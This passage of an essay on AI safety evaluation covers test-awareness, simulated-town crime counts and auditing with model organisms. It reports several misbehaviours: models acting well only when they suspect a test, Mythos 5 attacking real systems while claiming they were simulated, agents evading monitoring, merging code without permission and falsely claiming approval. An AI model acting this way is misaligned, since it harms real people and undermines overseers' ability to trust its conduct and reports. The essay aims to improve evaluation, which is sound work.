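| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
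| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% show why the reasons matter. Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly said that it would be too difficult. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's inclinations might attack often, and the rates did rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Clumsy agents would lower the crime count in Emergence World in the same way. (The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because most of its runs hit a limit on text length before they finished.)

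Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it did, but they were also much more likely to say that they might be in an alignment test, and better at identifying one when asked. Their better results may therefore not reflect progress in alignment.

In an invented example, an older and a newer model are equally willing to attack. Each attacks in 60% of runs when it doesn't suspect an alignment test, and never when it does. If the older model is suspicious in 2% of test runs and the newer one in 95%, the older model will attack in about 59% of test runs and the newer one in 3%.

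| Model | Attack rate in the test | Attack rate when it suspects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 58.8% | 60% |
| Newer | 3% | 60% |

The newer model has only become better at noticing tests, but anyone who saw only the test results would conclude that the developer had nearly solved the problem. A model that had learned to leave strangers alone, and that also happened to comment on being in a test, could produce the same results. The attack rate therefore can't be read as a measure of alignment unless we know how much the model's suspicion that it was being tested contributed to it.

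The models' stated reasons don't show whether better alignment explains the fall either, because a model that suspects an alignment test also has reason to write that an attack would be harmful. Looking only at runs in which a newer model voiced no suspicion may not help, because the model may have had suspicions it didn't voice, and those runs may differ in other ways, such as offering fewer chances to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the fall to better alignment. In a separate replay of the original incident, they noticed that suspicion of an alignment test generally led models not to attack, and thought this might partly explain why Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models.

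XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents this as a disagreement with Anthropic, which put more weight on improved training. In a September assessment of other incidents, Anthropic reported that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the training hadn't included. This result makes real improvement more plausible, but it concerns how a model reasons and doesn't show how much of the fall in attacks came from training. Both explanations could easily be partly right.

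### When nothing seems real

In the cases so far, suspicion has made models look better than they are, because a model that thinks somebody is judging its conduct has a reason to behave well. Suspicion can also make models look worse, because a model may see no reason to spare victims it thinks are imaginary. Järviniemi and colleagues call this second belief *simulation awareness* and measure it separately. A model can easily have one belief without the other. For example, it may know that a security exercise is artificial but assume that the examiners care only whether it succeeds.

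GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of how recognising a test can complicate a result. In 89% of its runs, it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack a real stranger, but the attacks still went beyond its instructions, even inside the simulation.

Models sometimes describe real systems as simulations. Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The model repeatedly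 wrote that it was in a simulation.

In July Anthropic attributed these incidents mainly to operational failures, because it thought the models believed their targets were part of the exercise. It later withdrew that explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the rest of the run, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make the internet look more real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but carried on unless the evidence was unambiguous.

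Järviniemi and colleagues found the same pattern in the UK incident. They added up to 16 clarifications to Mythos 5's notes, saying or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model more often than not said, when asked, that attacking was harmful and outside the task. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When they added a further note not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

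The model's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated were also one-sided. It argued that a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant showed the project was bait, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this, all supporting the conclusion that the target wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

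This weakens the explanation that a false belief caused the harm. Mythos 5 seems to have used the belief to justify something it was going to do anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the explanation either, because it recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. An internal research model fits better, since it stopped as soon as it realised that its targets were real. But when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

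Models often mention being in a simulation when they behave harmfully, but evaluators can't dismiss the behaviour for that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found models expressing awareness of a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. At that rate, a company running a million tasks would see thousands of cases. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

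A comparison of two tests may show how much these beliefs can affect results. In the institute's 100 scenarios, Opus 5 attacked in 1% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. In Anthropic's recreation of its own Mythos 5 incident, both models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, in every case only after stating that the environment was simulated. Neither test's results would have predicted the other's, but belief is only one possible explanation, because the tests also differed in their tasks and in what they counted as harmful.

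### Which way the crime count is biased

A model doesn't need to be very suspicious to notice that Emergence World is artificial, and it could draw two quite different conclusions from this.

A model that recognises the simulation as a test might conclude that the fires hurt nobody and burn down the library for the sake of the story. The crime count would then overstate how destructive the model would be at work. Or it might see tools labelled as criminal, infer that researchers are testing whether it will use them, and leave them alone. The count would then understate how destructive it would be. This problem is separate from role-play, since a model can play a part whether or not it recognises a test.

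The bias may also differ between models. The gap between 683 crimes and none would exaggerate the difference between the models if the Gemini agents treated the town as a game while the Claude agents treated it as a test, but not if the Claude agents just didn't want to hurt their neighbours. Searching the agents' reasoning for remarks about tests would help a little, though there would be less to search in the Grok town, where the agents had no separate reasoning stage.

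A better approach is to run the same model in four versions of the town. In two of them the prompt would say that safety researchers are assessing the residents' conduct, and in the other two it wouldn't mention assessment. Within each pair, one prompt would say that nothing in the town is real, and the other that the credits and buildings stand for the money and files of real users. The crime counts might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

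| What the prompt says about the town | Mentions an assessment | Doesn't mention one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is real | 200 | 600 |
| Real users' money and files are at stake | 10 | 100 |

The bottom right cell is closest to deployment, where the stakes are real and nobody has announced a test. With these numbers, telling the agents that nothing is real adds 500 crimes, while telling them about an assessment lowers the count by 90. A count of 400 in the original town, run with the original prompt, would overstate how much crime the model commits under deployment-like conditions, and a count of 20 would understate it. Each version would need several runs.

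The weakness of this design is that a model might not believe its prompt. An agent told that a burning library contains somebody's files may treat that as part of the story, and Mythos 5 hardly responded to 16 clarifications. So a difference between the four towns could show that a model is sensitive to these beliefs, but finding no difference wouldn't rule that out.

Comparing a model's test results with the same model's behaviour in real work is still the more direct check. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) shows that researchers can collect data on that behaviour. Zhang's team at Transluce, a research organisation, examined 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. It found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions. Some agents had merged changes into a project's main code without permission, or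 falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved them.

To use figures like these, an evaluator would have to match similar acts in the two settings. Punching someone has no counterpart in coding work, but stealing credits somewhat resembles using a password without permission, and falsely claiming to be poor somewhat resembles reporting that a broken program works. The evaluator would then divide violations by opportunities in each setting, since an agent in the town may get far more chances to steal than one writing software. If the resulting rate were much higher in the town than at work, the town results would overstate the model's misconduct at work, while a higher rate at work would mean that a clean record in the town was falsely reassuring.

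## Measurement that holds up better under pressure

The failures described so far have different causes, so a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, running Emergence World ten times with the same model would average out luck, but a model that recognises the test would probably do so in all ten runs.

### Repeating the test

Regressional Goodhart has the simplest remedy, which is to run the test more times. The noise in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so four runs halve it and a hundred cut it to a tenth. If the evaluator publishes an interval around each score, readers can see which gaps between models are too small to distinguish from noise.

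Averaging reduces the luck in the winner's score but doesn't remove it. To remove it, the developer has to test the winner again and publish only the new score. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good versions and can do 40 runs. With two runs each, the best average will be too high by about 1.3 standard deviations of a single run's noise. The developer could instead run each version once, run the best four another five times each, and judge those four only on the new runs. The overestimate then falls to about 0.5. Testing the final winner in another batch of runs, and publishing only that result whatever it is, would remove the overestimate completely.

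This works only if the developer accepts the result, because retesting until a good score comes up is selecting on noise again. Averages are also less reliable when crime spreads in cascades, because one bad run can outweigh the other nine. An evaluator should therefore publish every run's result as well as the mean.

Repeating a simulation can't fix an error that occurs in every run. If the prompt encourages punching, it does so in all ten runs, and adding more only narrows the interval around the wrong number. An AI judge's bias is also present in every run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for several kinds of misbehaviour, reports the scores from its two AI judges alongside their average, so readers can see how much a result depends on the judge.

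### Scoring consistency

Average accuracy is sometimes the wrong thing to report because it can hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they got credit only for families they solved consistently. One weaker model solved nearly every family at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently.

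Much of the fall among the best models comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will manage that about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). So the lower figure mostly reflects the same errors, counted in a way that suits someone who needs a task done properly every time. It also separates models that looked alike, widening the range of their scores from two points to twelve (80.5% to 92.4%). With 136 families, though, a score near 86% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

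The researchers work at Google, but *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that a rival's model came first, which slightly eases concerns about bias. The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The researchers built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general, and the five models used for the selection may be at a disadvantage.

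Consistency is worth measuring in a simulated town too, because a company would want to know how often a group of its agents goes wrong, as well as the average number of crimes. An evaluator could report the share of runs without any crime, though ten clean runs would be fairly weak evidence. If each run had a 26% chance of containing a crime, all ten would still be clean about 5% of the time.

### Stopping early

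In extremal Goodhart, the high score survives repetition but no longer means what it used to. The remedy is to apply less pressure, and the hard part is deciding when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues worked out a rule for this, which follows from their geometric picture of a walker who wants to go north but has an inaccurate compass. The walker has to know one extra thing, the largest angle by which the compass could be wrong. Call it θ. The rule then works like this:

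1. Among the directions the walls allow, take the one that makes the most progress in the compass direction.
2. Work out how much progress each metre brings. In an open field it is a full metre. Along a wall at an angle φ to the compass direction, it is only cos φ.
3. Keep walking as long as this figure is at least sin θ, and stop when it drops below.

The reason is that the path is φ degrees away from the compass direction, and true north could be another θ degrees away on the other side. If the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees, which is exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ, the walker may be heading south. In training, progress in the compass direction corresponds to the rise in the proxy score, and distance walked corresponds to how much the model's behaviour has changed. The developer therefore stops training when large changes in behaviour bring only small gains in the score.

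The rule is cautious, so it can reject good routes. Suppose the compass points north-north-east, 22.5 degrees off, and the walker knows only that it is off by at most 30 degrees. The walker reaches a wall running from north-west to south-east. Each metre walked north-west along the wall would bring the walker 0.7 metres further north, but only 0.38 metres further in the compass direction. Because 0.38 is less than sin 30° = 0.5, the walker stops and gives up a good route. As far as the walker knows, north could be 30 degrees to the other side of the compass direction, in which case the same route would lead away from north.

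When Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in their small artificial worlds, it prevented every fall in true performance. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the goal. Most of these experiments had no fall to prevent, so the researchers recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall is essential.

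The method also depends on a good estimate of θ. If the true angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the estimate, the outcome can be as bad as it would have been without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by comparing the proxy with an expensive direct measure of the goal, such as expert judgement. Measuring how far behaviour has moved is also expensive and imprecise in a large system. A developer training a language model would probably do something simpler, such as paying experts to judge the model's work periodically and stopping training when their ratings no longer improve. This works only as well as the experts' ratings, which could themselves become a target.

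Another way to limit pressure is to choose at random, with a preference for high scores, instead of always taking the top scorer. Thomas and Uminsky (2020) mention this proposal, made by Taylor in 2016, in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. In the earlier example of three possible answers, where a rare bad answer exploits a flaw in the scoring, taking the best of 100 draws gave an average acceptability of 0.47. A simple version of Taylor's proposal, picking at random from the top-scoring half of answers, gives 0.88, because the bad answer makes up only 2 of the 50 percentage points in that half. Thomas and Uminsky point out that the approach gives up some performance and depends on the original range of options being safe.

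### Scorecards and totals

The obvious remedy for a measure that leaves things out is to measure more things. Thomas and Uminsky recommend a "slate" of metrics, partly because it is harder to game several at once. Their example is the law firm Clifford Chance, which replaced billable hours, its single measure for bonuses, with seven criteria, including quality of work, integrity and mentoring.

Using several measures helps only if they measure different things. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a manual check for this. Before adding a benchmark to a set, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 answers from models. They accept it only if its subject, data, scoring or setting differs from those of the other benchmarks for the same failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining several proxies for one goal so that their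 errors partly cancel, but leave the method to future work. Errors that all the proxies share wouldn't cancel.

It is tempting to add the measures up. A weighted total, however, sets a price at which one thing can pay for another. Here is what happens if each crime in Emergence World costs one point and each public post earns either one point or four:

| Town | Crimes | Posts | Total at 1 point a post | Total at 4 points a post |
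|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 249 | 249 | 996 |
| Mixed | 352 | 360 | 8 | 1,088 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 12 | 10 | 46 |
| Grok | 183 | 18 | −165 | −111 |
| Gemini | 683 | 281 | −402 | 441 |

The mixed town comes first when each post earns four points, although seven of its ten residents died. A model trained on this total could make up for four punches by writing one more post. Changing the weights changes which behaviour earns points most easily, but there will always be one that does, and training will tend to produce it. The total is a new proxy metric, and it still leaves out anything that isn't on the list.

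Akkil and colleagues avoided this by printing their eleven indicators side by side, but a scorecard lets readers pick the row they like. Four of the five towns came first on at least one indicator. The Claude town passed the most laws, the mixed town wrote the most posts, and the Gemini town had the densest network of relationships, with 43 of 90 possible links. The GPT-5-mini town had no confirmed lies, so somebody could call it the most honest, even though everyone in it died within a week. Luck alone would produce many such claims. If five equally good towns were ranked at random on eleven unrelated indicators, any given town would have a 91% chance of coming first at least once.

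To prevent this, evaluators can name the main indicator before they see any results and set a minimum for each of the others. A town that misses any minimum then fails the evaluation, however many posts it publishes.

Thomas and Uminsky also advise consulting those most affected and combining numbers with people's own descriptions of what happened, since nobody can know in advance which measures will matter. For a simulated town, this would mean reading a sample of the logs. An evaluator who did so might have noticed that agents who already had credits were begging for more, before anyone thought to count lies.

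### Keeping the test out of reach

Evaluators usually defend against gaming by keeping test questions secret. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of their questions and kept the rest private. Outsiders can check the quality of the public questions, and comparing a model's scores on the two sets can reveal contamination. But an evaluator who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the private questions there, and they stay secret only if the developer doesn't keep them. Secrecy also can't stop a developer from training on similar questions.

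Emergence AI released its prompts and logs rather than keeping them private, which makes the study easier to check but also lets any developer practise on the simulated town.

A developer can also keep some measures out of training, even if they are public. Suppose a company trains a model on one test of honesty and never on another. If the first score rises by 30 points and the second by only 5, most of the improvement is probably specific to the first test. The second test stays useful only while the company doesn't use it to make decisions, such as which version to release.

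Outside evaluators have less reason to want a good score. In August 2025, Anthropic published findings on its *Alignment Science Blog* from an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models. Rivals have an incentive to find faults, though two companies that expect to repeat the exercise might also go easy on each other.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR unpublished internal material, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. METR also drew on its own earlier tests of Claude models on software tasks. An outsider with this access can examine much more than the published scores, but still depends on the company for most of the evidence.

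None of this helps if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test, so the test also has to look more like ordinary work. In March 2026, Anthropic described a "realism win rate", which measures how hard it is to tell records of its automated audits from records of real use. The company used it to test whether giving the auditing AI real deployment resources made the audits more convincing. The win rate is also a proxy, since the model being tested might notice clues that the comparison misses.

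### Testing the test

When a test finds no misbehaviour, the model may be behaving well, or the test may be unable to detect it when it doesn't. Evaluators can check by running the test on models that misbehave in known ways, which researchers call *model organisms*, and seeing whether their scores differ from those of well-behaved models.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bloom* for a tool that measures how often a model shows a particular behaviour. A researcher describes the behaviour, and the tool invents scenarios, runs them and scores the results. Anthropic reports that, for each of ten unusual behaviours, the researchers compared a normal Claude model with a version instructed to behave that way. The scores separated the two models in nine cases. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the conversations, they found that the normal model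 promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so the tool's scores were probably right in that case too.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that, on a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The bad answers are therefore recognisable. This makes a model that has been told to misbehave easy to catch, but a capable model with bad aims could also recognise those answers and avoid them.

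*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test of the audits Anthropic carries out before releasing a model. Three of the five models tested had learned in training to sabotage Anthropic, and the other two were harmless. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model.

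That is a perfect result from a small sample. An audit that caught 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless models would clear both harmless ones just as often. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing, as the word "overt" in the title indicates.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, that it doesn't admit to when asked. An auditing agent's success rate varied greatly with how the models had been trained. Models that learned the behaviour from made-up documents were easier to audit than those that learned from demonstrations, and further training against confessing made auditing harder. In another case, Anthropic released a model that learned to exploit the biases of reward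 models and hid this aim from automated testing.

The choice of training method is a problem for this approach. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that research on the inner workings of models with planted flaws depends "strongly and unpredictably" on the training recipe. A test that catches a planted flaw may therefore miss the same flaw when it arises by accident. If a test misses a planted flaw, though, its designers know that it can fail to detect that flaw.

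### Rebuilding the crime count

A better version of the Emergence World study could combine these remedies. The table compares the original crime count with a possible replacement.

| Feature | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Successful ones only | Attempted and successful, listed separately |
| Unit | Total per town | Rate per living agent per day |
| Survival | A separate indicator | A minimum every town must meet |
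| Deception | A separate indicator | Audited episodes per living agent per day, with a maximum |
| Roles | One cast of ten | Three casts, some without confrontational jobs |
| Prompt | Offers influence for punching | Each cast plays with and without this offer |
| Runs | One published per town | Ten per combination, all published |
| Predictions | None recorded | Written down before the first run |

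Counting attempts stops clumsy agents from looking peaceful. The rate makes towns with different lifespans comparable, and counting episodes keeps a repeated lie from inflating the total. The auditors should also check a random sample of actions the classifier didn't flag, to estimate how many lies it misses.

Comparing the two versions of the prompt would show how much of the crime depends on the reward. The researchers should write down the fall in crime they expect without the reward, such as a drop of at least half in the Gemini town's attempted crimes. On the third day of each run, they should also record a forecast of how it will end. These forecasts would test Akkil and colleagues' claim that early behaviour predicts how a town ends up.

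Before trusting the new measure, the researchers should try it on models they have altered themselves, without telling the auditors which is which:

| Altered model | Likely original crime count | Measure that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Steals and punches | High | Attempted crimes |
| Lies to get credits | Zero | Audited deception |
| Does almost nothing | Near zero | Survival |
| Behaves well only when it suspects a test | Zero | None of them |

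This design would take considerable money and time. Three casts, two prompts and ten runs make 60 towns per model, or 240 for the original four models. Akkil and colleagues ran five towns and logged 70,489 actions, so 240 towns would produce about 3.4 million. They give no prices, but at one to ten cents an action, the agents alone would cost between $34,000 and $340,000. At the original rate, the deception classifier would produce around 3,900 flags, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take one person about six months. The towns run in real time, so running them one after another would take nearly ten years, and the researchers would therefore have to run many at once.

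They could save money by starting with two runs of each combination and adding more only where the results are close, as long as they set the rule for adding runs beforehand. Shortening the runs would be a worse way to save, because the classifier flagged no lies in the Claude town until the tenth day.

Even the full study could miss rare crimes. If a model's 60 towns ran for a total of 9,000 agent-days without an attempted crime, the true rate could still be one per 3,000 agent-days, or higher if crimes come in bursts. At one per 3,000, a company with a thousand such agents would see an attempted crime about every three days.

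The study also couldn't show that agents who leave their neighbours' credits alone will leave a customer's data alone. Showing that would still require records of the same models at work. If developers began to train on the new measure, its designers would have to continually write new casts and towns and keep some private, which would make scores harder to compare from year to year.
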